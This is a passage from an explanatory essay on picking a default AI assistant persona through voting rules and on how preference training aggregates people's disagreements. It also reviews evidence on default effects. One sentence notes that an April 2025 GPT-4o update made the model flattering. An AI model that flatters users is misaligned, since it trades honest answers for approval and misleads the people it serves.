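It is tempting to look for a rule without any of these drawbacks. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can meet even a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five:

- The rule copes with any rankings people might submit.
- It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties, and never a loop.
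- If everyone prefers one persona to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two personas depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

With three or more options, every possible rule breaks at least one of them.

Head-to-head voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of people rank Direct first, then Middle, then Warm. Another third rank Middle first, then Warm, then Direct, and the rest rank Warm first, then Direct, then Middle. Two thirds prefer Direct to Middle, two thirds prefer Middle to Warm, and two thirds prefer Warm to Direct. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning a persona that beats every other one head to head. Whichever persona the developer picks, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

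The Borda count always gives a ranking, but it breaks the fourth condition. Suppose we add a persona called Pirate to the original example, and everyone ranks it last. Middle wins with 223 points, Warm gets 193, Direct gets 184 and Pirate gets none. Now suppose the 42 people who like Direct best move Pirate up to second place. Middle falls to 181 and Warm to 151, so Direct wins with 184, although nobody has changed which of Direct and Middle they prefer.

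Some critics think the fourth condition is too strict. If someone ranks two other personas between Direct and Middle, that is weak evidence that they see a big difference between Direct and Middle. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group which wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to relax this condition. Many rules do, and they can still choose different winners. In their example, 23 people rank three options, and the majorities form a loop. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each choose a different winner. Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head results and, when three options form a loop, ignores the narrowest majority.

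Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so a developer can avoid it by asking users for ratings instead. One method is to compare the personas' median (middle) ratings, which in the example are 0 for Direct, 3 for Middle and 8 for Warm. This method satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted for ratings. However, the philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that if people might have very different standards for their ratings, the ratings contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies. A developer who uses ratings therefore has to work out how different users' scales compare.

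### When the options lie on one line

The other good way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to drop its first condition, because a rule doesn't need to work for rankings that nobody holds. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person has a favourite point and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction. Someone whose favourite level of directness is 8 out of 10 will then prefer 6 to 3, and 9 to 10.

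The three personas fit this pattern if they are placed in the order Direct, Middle, Warm. The first choices of the 42 and the 35 are at the ends, and the 23 prefer Middle. With three options, the pattern holds if nobody ranks the middle one last. The loop described above doesn't fit, because a third of those people ranked Middle last.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a loop, and the median person's favourite is the Condorcet winner. If we line up the 100 people by their favourite persona, the first 42 want Direct, the next 23 want Middle and the last 35 want Warm. The 50th and 51st both want Middle, so Middle wins. (Black's result is for an odd number of voters, but it also holds for an even number if the two people in the middle agree.) Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that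 any proposal to one side of the median loses because the median person and everyone on the other side prefer the median.

The median is also very hard to manipulate. Suppose five people choose 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9 as their ideal levels of directness, so the median is 6. The person who wants 8 can't raise the result by claiming to want 10, because 6 is still in the middle. Claiming less than 6 would lower the result, moving it further from 8. If the developer used the average instead, the person who wants 9 could raise it from 5.6 to 5.8 by saying 10.

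Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied choices along a line where each person likes a point less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. He considered rules that ask people only for their favourite point, treat everyone equally and never choose a point when everyone would prefer another. Among these, the rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting are exactly those that take the median of the votes and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters.

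The developer can legitimately use fixed ballots to protect users from constant small changes to the default. If the current default has a directness of 4, the developer could add two fixed ballots at 4 to the five real ones. The seven ballots are then 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the median is 4. The default will move only if at least four of the five people want it to move in the same direction. Fixed ballots don't give anyone a reason to lie, but they favour the status quo, so the developer should have to defend the number of them publicly before the vote.

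Preferences about directness alone are probably close to single-peaked. There will be exceptions, such as people who like a blunt assistant or a very gentle one but find anything in between evasive. A few of them do little harm. Even if 14 of the 42 people who prefer Direct ranked Middle last, Middle would still beat Warm by 51 to 49. Discussion may also help. *Social Choice Theory* cites experiments in which people stated their preferences before and after group deliberation. The results are consistent with the idea that talking leads people to see the options along a shared line. More evidence is needed, and people who agree on the line may still disagree about where on it the assistant should be.

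### Why this can fail when several traits vary

Direct, Middle and Warm lie on one line only because warmth rises as directness falls. If another persona is both direct and warm, or if length and formality also vary, there may be no line that fits everyone's preferences.

Suppose three people score personas from 0 to 100 on warmth and length, and each prefers the persona closest to their ideal on a chart of the two traits. Femi wants a warmth of 20 and a length of 20. Grace wants 80 and 20, and Hugo wants 50 and 80. The table shows how far each of four personas is from each person's ideal, so lower numbers are better.

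| Persona | Warmth | Length | Distance for Femi | Distance for Grace | Distance for Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 55 | 35 | 69 | 39 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 90 | 60 | 81 | 41 | 45 |

Femi and Hugo prefer B to A. Grace and Hugo prefer C to B. Femi and Grace prefer D to C. Everyone has voted honestly, and three majority votes have moved the group from A to D, which all three people like less than A.

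McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary on several dimensions, majority preferences normally form loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These loops can generally be expected to include almost every option, so whoever sets the order of the votes can lead a majority from almost any starting point to almost any other. When the options are personas, the developer usually sets that order.

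Taking the median of each trait separately doesn't fully solve the problem. For Femi, Grace and Hugo, it gives a warmth of 50 and a length of 20, but Femi and Hugo would both prefer a warmth of 30 and a length of 40. The method still resists gaming if people's wishes about one trait don't depend on the others. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers that case along with the one-dimensional one. But people's wishes about warmth and formality often do depend on each other, as their wishes about jokes and blunt criticism do.

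Sometimes the traits that win separate votes can't be combined. Suppose one person wants examples and caveats, another wants caveats and answers under 50 words, and a third wants examples and answers under 50 words. Each feature wins by two to one, but no answer can have all three if the examples and caveats take more than 50 words. If the developer holds the votes one after another and lets earlier results limit later ones, the feature voted on last will lose. According to *The Condorcet set*, the order of voting can change the outcome whenever separate majority votes produce an inconsistent result.

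The danger is smaller in practice than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. Miller thinks the usual description of majority rule in several dimensions as "chaotic" may be exaggerated. Loops also become much less likely if preferences lean even slightly in a common direction instead of being spread evenly over every possible ranking. And a developer chooses from a finite set of personas. Four personas make only six head-to-head contests, and the developer can count them all from one set of rankings and publish the results. This leaves no order of votes to manipulate, although the choice of which personas to include still matters.

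### How organised users could sway the result

People who care a lot about an assistant's manner gather in forums, and some of them will organise. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule can fully prevent strategic voting. Any rule that accepts all rankings, always names one winner and can elect at least three different options either lets one voter decide every result or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences.

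Rules differ in how easily voters can manipulate them. Under the Borda count, with one joke persona, Pirate, on the ballot, at least 40 of the 42 people who prefer Direct must rank Pirate second for Direct to win. With two joke personas, 20 are enough, because each can push Middle down two places. When people complained that voters could exploit the method, Borda reportedly answered that it was meant for honest people. A developer who uses it should at least leave out personas that nobody wants.

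Ratings are easier to exploit because people can exaggerate. In the example, Warm has the best average, but the people who prefer Direct like Middle slightly better than Warm. If 15 of them rate Middle 10 instead of 2, Middle wins. With median ratings, it takes 28. Exaggerating can also backfire. If 15 of the 23 people who prefer Middle cut Warm's rating from 8 to 0 to help Middle, Warm's average falls to 4.14 and Middle's stays at 4.19, but Direct, which all 23 rated 0, wins with 4.20.

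Some strategic voting is fairly harmless. In the runoff, 13 of the people who prefer Direct could give their first-round votes to Middle. Middle and Warm would then advance to the second round, and Middle would win by 65 to 35. These voters would be supporting a compromise they prefer to the likely winner, and the philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue there is nothing wrong with that. Ranking Pirate second is different, because nobody wants Pirate.

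In this example, neither group can gain under the head-to-head count by falsely ranking Middle last. If at least 16 people who prefer Direct do so, Warm, the option they like least, becomes the winner. If enough people who prefer Warm do so, they create a loop, and ranked pairs then selects Middle or Direct, never Warm. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result implies that voters could manipulate the outcome under some other sets of preferences.

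In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for methods of training AI models that people can't game. In one, people vote separately on each request the model will face, and the method counts only which of two answers they prefer, so exaggerating how strongly they prefer it has no effect. This would suit a default persona whose manner is set separately for each kind of request. The method's main limitation is that it assumes a person's overall satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction with each answer. That assumption fails for people who also care about consistency across answers, such as someone who finds it unsettling when an assistant is tender about a break-up and curt about a biopsy.

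The other method is to draw one person at random and do what they want. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. But in the example, this method has a 42% chance of choosing Direct, which 58 people like least, and its expected average rating is about 4.6, compared with 5.34 for Warm.

Choosing the voters at random does more to stop organised groups from swaying the result than any of these counting rules. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and 50,000 of them coordinate through a forum. If all 50,000 vote in an open online poll with 200,000 participants, they cast a quarter of the votes. If the developer instead invites a random sample of 6,000 users, it can expect about three of them to be from the group. The developer should also keep running totals secret, because people need to know roughly how others are voting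 to work out how misstating their own preferences would help them.

### Which rule suits which aim

For broad acceptance, the developer should choose the Condorcet winner and name ranked pairs in advance as the fallback if there is a loop. The strongest objection is that people can broadly accept a persona they are indifferent to. In the example, 77 of the 100 people give Middle a score of 3 out of 10 or lower, and it wins mainly because each side dislikes the other's favourite even more.

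If the developer wants the highest average satisfaction, it should choose the persona with the highest average rating, which is Warm. But Warm's lead depends on treating everyone's points as equal. Making Warm the default also gives 42 people a persona they rate 0, unless they select a more direct preset.

Protecting the worst-off again selects Middle. Compared with Warm, Middle is rated 2 points higher by each of the 42 people who prefer Direct, but 7 points lower by each of the 35 who prefer Warm. The rule would still choose Middle if only one person preferred Direct. With thousands of voters, it may also fail to pick a winner, because every persona will probably get a 0 from someone. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, then the third-lowest, and so on. A more practical approach is to compare the average ratings of large groups, such as the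 speakers of each language, but then the result depends on who defines the groups.

Developers can also combine aims. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. For example, a developer might choose the persona with the highest average among those that no group rates below 2, though the developer would have to justify that cutoff. Only Middle meets it in this case, but with a larger slate the rule could exclude a persona that one group can't stand without giving that group control over the rest of the decision.

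For most default personas, the Condorcet winner is the best starting point. Choosing it doesn't require comparing how strongly different users feel, and users gain less by exaggerating. The developer should still collect ratings and publish them beside the result. If the winner's average rating is well below a rival's, as Middle's is here, the developer has reason to look for a better compromise and hold another vote. Two complications are specific to AI assistants. Standard preference training behaves more like a Borda count than like head-to-head voting, and the median user's favourite may not suit the people who never change a setting.

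Whatever the aim, the developer should publish the rule before it sees any votes, because anyone who knew the 100 rankings could make Direct, Middle or Warm win by picking the right rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) suggests a procedure for choosing the rule in place of the organiser. It repeatedly splits the voters into two random halves, applies each acceptable rule to both, and selects the rule whose results differ least between the halves on average. In the example, the two halves would have different plurality winners in about a third of splits, but different Borda winners in fewer than one in a hundred.

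This is a good test of whether a result depends on who happened to be in the sample, but it can't replace choosing an aim. In a sample of 6,000 with the same mix of preferences, plurality would easily pass the test while reliably electing the persona that 58% of people like least.

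## What preference training does when people disagree

A developer who trains the assistant on everyone's pooled comparisons instead of holding a vote is still applying a voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training often amounts to a Borda count, even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

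A reward model is the scoring function that a developer fits to people's picks. It gives each answer only one score, so information about how people disagreed is lost.

### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted share of people who prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). That share is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 88% when A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

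Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out what this does when people disagree. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, the scores rank answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count here is its average win rate, meaning the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The proof is short:

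- Raising one answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival. At the best fit, no small change to the score improves the predictions. Calculus shows that this happens only when the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count.
- An answer with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate. It therefore also has a higher Borda count, and the two orders match.

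For example, the scores that best fit the 100 people's rankings of Direct, Middle and Warm are about 0.53 for Middle, 0.12 for Warm and 0 for Direct.

| Contest | Actual share for the winner | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Middle against Direct | 58% | 63% |
| Middle against Warm | 65% | 60% |
| Warm against Direct | 58% | 53% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 5 points, but the errors cancel out. Middle's two shares add up to 123, its Borda count, in both columns.

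When one manner scores slightly higher than the others, the last stage of training can make the model use it almost every time. Developers reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the final share of each kind of answer is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(strength × score), where strength is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the starting model used all three manners equally often, a strength of 1 would give 44% Middle, 30% Warm and 26% Direct, while a strength of 10 would give 98% Middle.

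### Majority labels and single labels

Some developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on these labels gives the same ranking as Copeland's rule, which orders answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Middle wins two contests, Warm wins one and Direct wins none. Copeland's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first. When three personas form a loop, each wins one contest, so they tie.

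The Borda count can reject the first choice of a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. With majority labels, blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this problem is rarer in practice than in theory. Usually only one person labels each pair of answers, so every recorded result is 100 to 0. They prove that a reward model trained on such data gives the top score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

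But this Condorcet winner comes from the recorded labels and may differ from the population's. If one randomly chosen person decides each contest, Middle has a 58% chance of beating Direct and a 65% chance of beating Warm, so it wins both only 38% of the time. The argument also fits single answers better than personas. A warm manner appears in answers to thousands of requests, and a reward model that detects warmth will combine the labels from all of them, so the Borda result is probably the better guide for a persona.

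### Whether this makes the default bland

Under a Borda count, an answer that most people mildly like can beat one that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call the effect "mediocrity promotion" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). In their example, three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths.

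| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Standard training ranks medium first, even though it has the lowest average. If each person chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, 50.3% of picks favour medium over long, and the same share favour it over short. Medium would also win a head-to-head vote, so the Borda count isn't the only cause of this ranking. The comparisons contain too little information about how much groups A and B care.

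People's choices contain some information about how strongly they feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example that fits emoji well. Suppose 70% of people like emoji slightly and pick the version with emoji 73% of the time, while the other 30% dislike emoji enough that they never pick it. The version with emoji gets 51% of the picks (0.7 × 73%) and wins. If the 70% cared less and picked it only 62% of the time, it would get 43% and lose. People choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so inconsistent choices are evidence of weak preferences. But someone who already rejects emoji every time can't reject them more often, so the result is the same whether the 30% find emoji irritating or unbearable.

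Nobody seems to have directly tested whether preference training makes an assistant blander than its users would choose. The closest evidence comes from Shirali and colleagues, who analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four responses as candidates and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. The Borda winner was a response that no group ranked first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. However, the researchers picked this question as an illustration, and a survey about cars is weak evidence about an assistant's tone.

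They also trained a small Llama model on labels from three simulated groups who wanted long, short and medium-length text. The standard reward model agreed with the groups' true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. So the problem seems real but modest, at least for simulated people who care only about length.

The evidence from existing assistants is mixed. The survey behind Community Alignment found that 21 models' ordinary answers covered a much narrower range than people's preferences. The theory predicts this, but similar training data and company guidelines could also explain it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flattering rather than bland, and flattery may be what wins mild approval from a broad range of users.

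### How near-duplicates change the winner

Suppose 60 people prefer persona X to persona Y and 40 prefer Y, so X wins. Now add Y2, a slightly worse copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y.

| | X | Y | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 people (X, then Y, then Y2) | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 people (Y, then Y2, then X) | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The minority's persona, Y, now wins because it always beats its copy, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. With majority labels, X would still beat both Y and the copy by 60 to 40.

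Adding the copy, Y2, puts Y ahead of X only if more than 80 of the 100 people prefer Y to Y2. If they split evenly between Y and Y2, each gets 90 points and X keeps its lead.

Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common in preference training because a language model tends to write the same answer in slightly different forms. A chatty model might draft a terse reply, a chatty reply, and the same chatty reply with a paragraph of padding. If nearly everyone dislikes the padding, including the padded reply helps the unpadded chatty reply beat the terse one.

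Even without copies, the winner can depend on which other answers each one is compared with. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the other two. They also found that, in a set of 1,519 Pew survey questions, changing the mix of answers being compared could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and the top choice in 9%.

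Halpern and colleagues describe one proposed repair, which weights each answer by how much of the range of possible answers lies closest to it. Near-duplicates then split the weight that a distinctive answer would get alone. If people's preferences differ only slightly between nearly identical answers, adding a near-duplicate provably has little effect on the scores. In the example, suppose X gets half the weight and Y and Y2 get a quarter each. Y now overtakes X only if more than about 90 people prefer Y to Y2, up from 80. This is an improvement, but Y still wins if all 100 people prefer it to Y2.

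The weights also depend on what counts as similar. A measure based on subject matter would treat the blunt and warm replies about the cover letter as near-duplicates because they give the same advice, even though a vote on personas is meant to choose between those tones. A developer with a fixed slate can more simply remove near-duplicates and use the same number of answers from each persona.

### How much satisfaction training can lose

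In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and that the developer gets unlimited comparisons but perhaps only one from each person.

People don't always pick the answer they value more. The chance that they pick it is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value between the two answers and β (beta) measures how consistently people choose. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 4.6, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

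With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard training, achieves this limit exactly. If the developer doesn't restrict how far training moves the model from its starting point, standard training has a distortion no higher than the square of this limit. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

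| Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | β | Nash learning: distortion at most | Standard training: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

If the best persona would give people an average satisfaction of 0.7 and β is 4.6, Nash learning guarantees an average of at least 0.30 (0.7 / 2.34), while the known guarantee for standard training is 0.13. These are worst cases, and a typical result could be far better. The guarantees get worse as people's choices become more consistent, because inconsistency is the only sign of weak preferences in this kind of data.

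The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses an example in which comparisons can't identify the best persona. Suppose 19% of people value one persona at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value that persona at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first persona's average value is 0.19, and every other persona's is 0.08. But with β at 4.6, every head-to-head comparison splits evenly, so the results don't show which persona has the highest average. A method that relies on them has to guess, and with many personas to choose from, it will probably miss the best one.

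In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model, which can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or even have no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

Suppose most comparisons are between one of the model's drafts and a polished answer that the model can hardly ever produce. Most people love the polished answer and mildly like draft A, while a tiny minority loves only draft B. Because of that minority, draft B may beat the polished answer slightly more often than draft A does. Draft B then gets the higher score, even though draft A would satisfy people far more on average. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here because it compares the model only with alternatives the model could become.

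Haghtalab also co-wrote *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which is more reassuring about standard training. It shows that this training can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared answers come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs before training. Otherwise, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore collect comparisons of answers from the model it is about to train instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers. However, a model that is useful on average can still serve one group of users badly.

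### Why Nash learning may not give a steady persona

Nash learning treats training as a game between two versions of the model instead of giving each answer a score. A version wins when people prefer its answer to the other's, and the goal is a version that no opponent can beat more than half the time. When the options come from a fixed list, this matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each option a probability of being chosen instead of picking a single winner.

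The rule gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 100% if there is one, so it would choose Middle in the main example. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is no Condorcet winner, people's majority preferences must contain a loop. In that case, the lottery mixes several options. Suppose Direct beats Middle by 70 to 30, Middle beats Warm by 60 to 40, and Warm beats Direct by 55 to 45. The lottery gives Warm 57%, Direct 29% and Middle 14%, and no persona can beat this mixture more than half the time.

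A mixture is a fair way to handle a loop, but it isn't one steady default. The job applicant could get a gentle reply on Monday and a blunt one on Tuesday without having changed anything. A developer could draw one persona for each user and keep it, but two colleagues would then have different defaults for no reason they could see. For a default persona, a rule that selects one winner, such as ranked pairs, is a better way to break the loop, even though Nash learning's guarantee no longer applies.

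*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes another family of rules, which aim to give different groups proportional influence. All of these rules except the limiting version can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Proportional influence makes sense when an assistant can give varied answers to a contested question, but it is hard to apply when the assistant must have a single manner.

### Recording who gave which label

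Anonymous data hides some disagreements completely. If half of people pick a warm answer over a plain one, everyone may be indifferent, or people may be split into two camps with strong, opposite views. Telling these cases apart takes two comparisons per person, because people in a camp will probably make the same choice twice, while indifferent people will often switch. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types of people exist and how common they are. To link each person's comparisons, a developer only needs to give that person a random ID and store it with their labels.

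When the groups are labelled, a developer can train a separate reward model for each group and average the scores. Shirali and colleagues suggest this after studying methods that skip the reward model. They prove that, with more than three types of people, a method of the kind they study can reliably find the policy that is best on average only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. In their length experiment, training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised the reward model's accuracy from 89.6% to 93.9%, but collecting such labels takes many more judgments.

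Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could use group preferences once it has them. If people's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its measurable features, one list of numbers can summarise what a model does for everybody. Multiplying that list by a group's preferences gives the group's gain or loss compared with choosing answers at random. The developer can then require that no language group ends up worse off than it would under random choice. However, the additive assumption fails for traits such as humour and bluntness.

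Aouad and colleagues propose a fix that needs no labels. Their sign estimator counts only how often the preferred answer has the higher score, not by how much. In tests on simulated copies of real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it assumes that people's differences from the average are symmetrical. They aren't in the emoji example, where a large group mildly likes emoji and a smaller one hates them. The sign estimator would still favor the answer the 51% prefer.

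### When the reward model can't fit everyone's preferences

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it uses the same parameters for every answer. As a result, it can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, which violates Arrow's unanimity condition, a condition every standard voting rule meets.

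Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens. Training can separate answers only by a limited total amount, and more of that separation goes to differences that are large or appear in many comparisons. If thousands of comparisons involve length and only a few involve condescension, the reward model might fit length well and score a condescending answer above one that everybody prefers. Earlier work proved that such failures are possible for the simplest reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove the same for more flexible ones, including small neural networks.

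For simple reward models, balancing the data so that comparisons cover every kind of difference equally can rule out the failure. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority ranking. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, balancing comparisons across traits is an easy precaution.

Making a reward model more detailed doesn't always help. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a reward model that registers only length can't distinguish a warm answer from a cold one of the same length, while one that registers every difference may uncover loops in people's preferences that no single set of scores can fit. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

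### Keeping the vote separate from the training

A developer that has held a vote on personas should make sure that later training doesn't overturn the result. It can do this by asking evaluators which answer better fits the published description of the winning persona, rather than which answer they like better. People who would never choose that persona for themselves can still judge whether a reply is too blunt for it. They will disagree less about fit than about which answer they like, so pooling their labels does less harm.

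The developer will still need ordinary preference comparisons for other qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear, and training on these can also change the assistant's manner. To limit this, the developer can show evaluators pairs of answers written in the same manner. It should also run the same requests through the model before and after each round of training and measure the warmth, length and directness of the replies. If they have moved away from the persona that won, the developer should correct the training or hold another vote.

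## Allowing for people who never change the default

The default matters most to people who never open the settings. If their tastes differ from other users' tastes, the developer may serve users best by choosing a persona that would lose a vote among all users.

### How much defaults affect what people end up with

The default effect is people's tendency to end up with whichever option applies if they do nothing. The classic evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that many American employers offer. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had begun enrolling new employees automatically. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) summarises that study and later ones. Automatic enrolment can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points, and about three quarters of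 participants initially keep both the default savings rate and the default investments, although they could change either.

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported a similar gap in organ donation. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) puts the percentage of people on record as donors in the high nineties in countries that count everyone as a donor unless they object, and far lower in countries where people have to sign up. But those figures measure legal status, not transplants. Relatives can often still refuse, and Lin, Osman and colleagues argued in 2018 that relatives may doubt that someone wanted to donate if that person simply never objected. The countries also differ in ways other than the default.

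Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, all comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the average rise was 27 percentage points. But the results varied very widely, so the average is a poor forecast for any one product. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed a decrease. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices, which is probably the closest category to an assistant's settings.

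Default effects can also shrink with time. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among employees hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied about 118,000 people hired at nine companies just before or just after the companies introduced automatic saving policies. Extrapolating from early behaviour, as the first studies did, suggests these policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues put the rise at 0.6% after allowing for people who caught up by themselves, opted out, changed jobs or withdrew their money.

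They also found that many people reject a default they notice. In 21 plans that raised employees' savings rates on set dates unless they objected, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. An earlier estimate of acceptance was about 85%, but the rejections it counted were mostly from people who had opted out before the first increase was due.

Defaults also seem to matter less when people have time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people took longer, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. Most users probably never stop to decide what tone they want from an assistant, which suggests a strong default effect. But they see the tone in every answer, so someone who dislikes it is reminded of it far more often than someone with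 a badly chosen pension is reminded of theirs.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three reasons: effort, implied endorsement, and the use of the default as a reference point.

Finding a setting and changing it takes time, attention and effort. On the web, a ChatGPT user has to open the profile menu, select Personalization and find the list called "Base style and tone". The warmth and emoji controls are in another part of the same menu, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*. Someone who knows the controls exist can do this in less than a minute, so finding out about them probably takes more effort than changing them. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* was still introducing readers to the personality menu after GPT-5 came out.

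People may also take the default as a recommendation. OpenAI calls Default "the standard ChatGPT style", and a newcomer could reasonably assume the company tested it and found it best. This effect is weaker when people distrust whoever set the default.

People judge alternatives against what they already have, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. If two people with the same tastes get used to different assistants, one warm and one plain, each may prefer to keep the one they have. The first will notice that plain answers lack sympathy, and the second that warm ones are padded.

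Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each cause. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or a reference point was likely to play a role, but the size of the effect did not vary with the ratings for effort. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because hardly any of the studies varied how difficult it was to switch. Real policies do vary in how difficult they make switching. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

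The remedy depends on why people keep the default. A simpler menu helps people who find switching a chore. People who take the default as advice need to hear that it is only a starting point. People who are attached to what they know need a few days with an alternative, because a single sample answer won't be enough.

### How many people change an assistant's settings

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of users who select a personality other than Default or adjust a trait. The closest figures are about which model users choose.

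Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to select one. GPT-5 turned reasoning on automatically for some requests. On 10 August 2025, a few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

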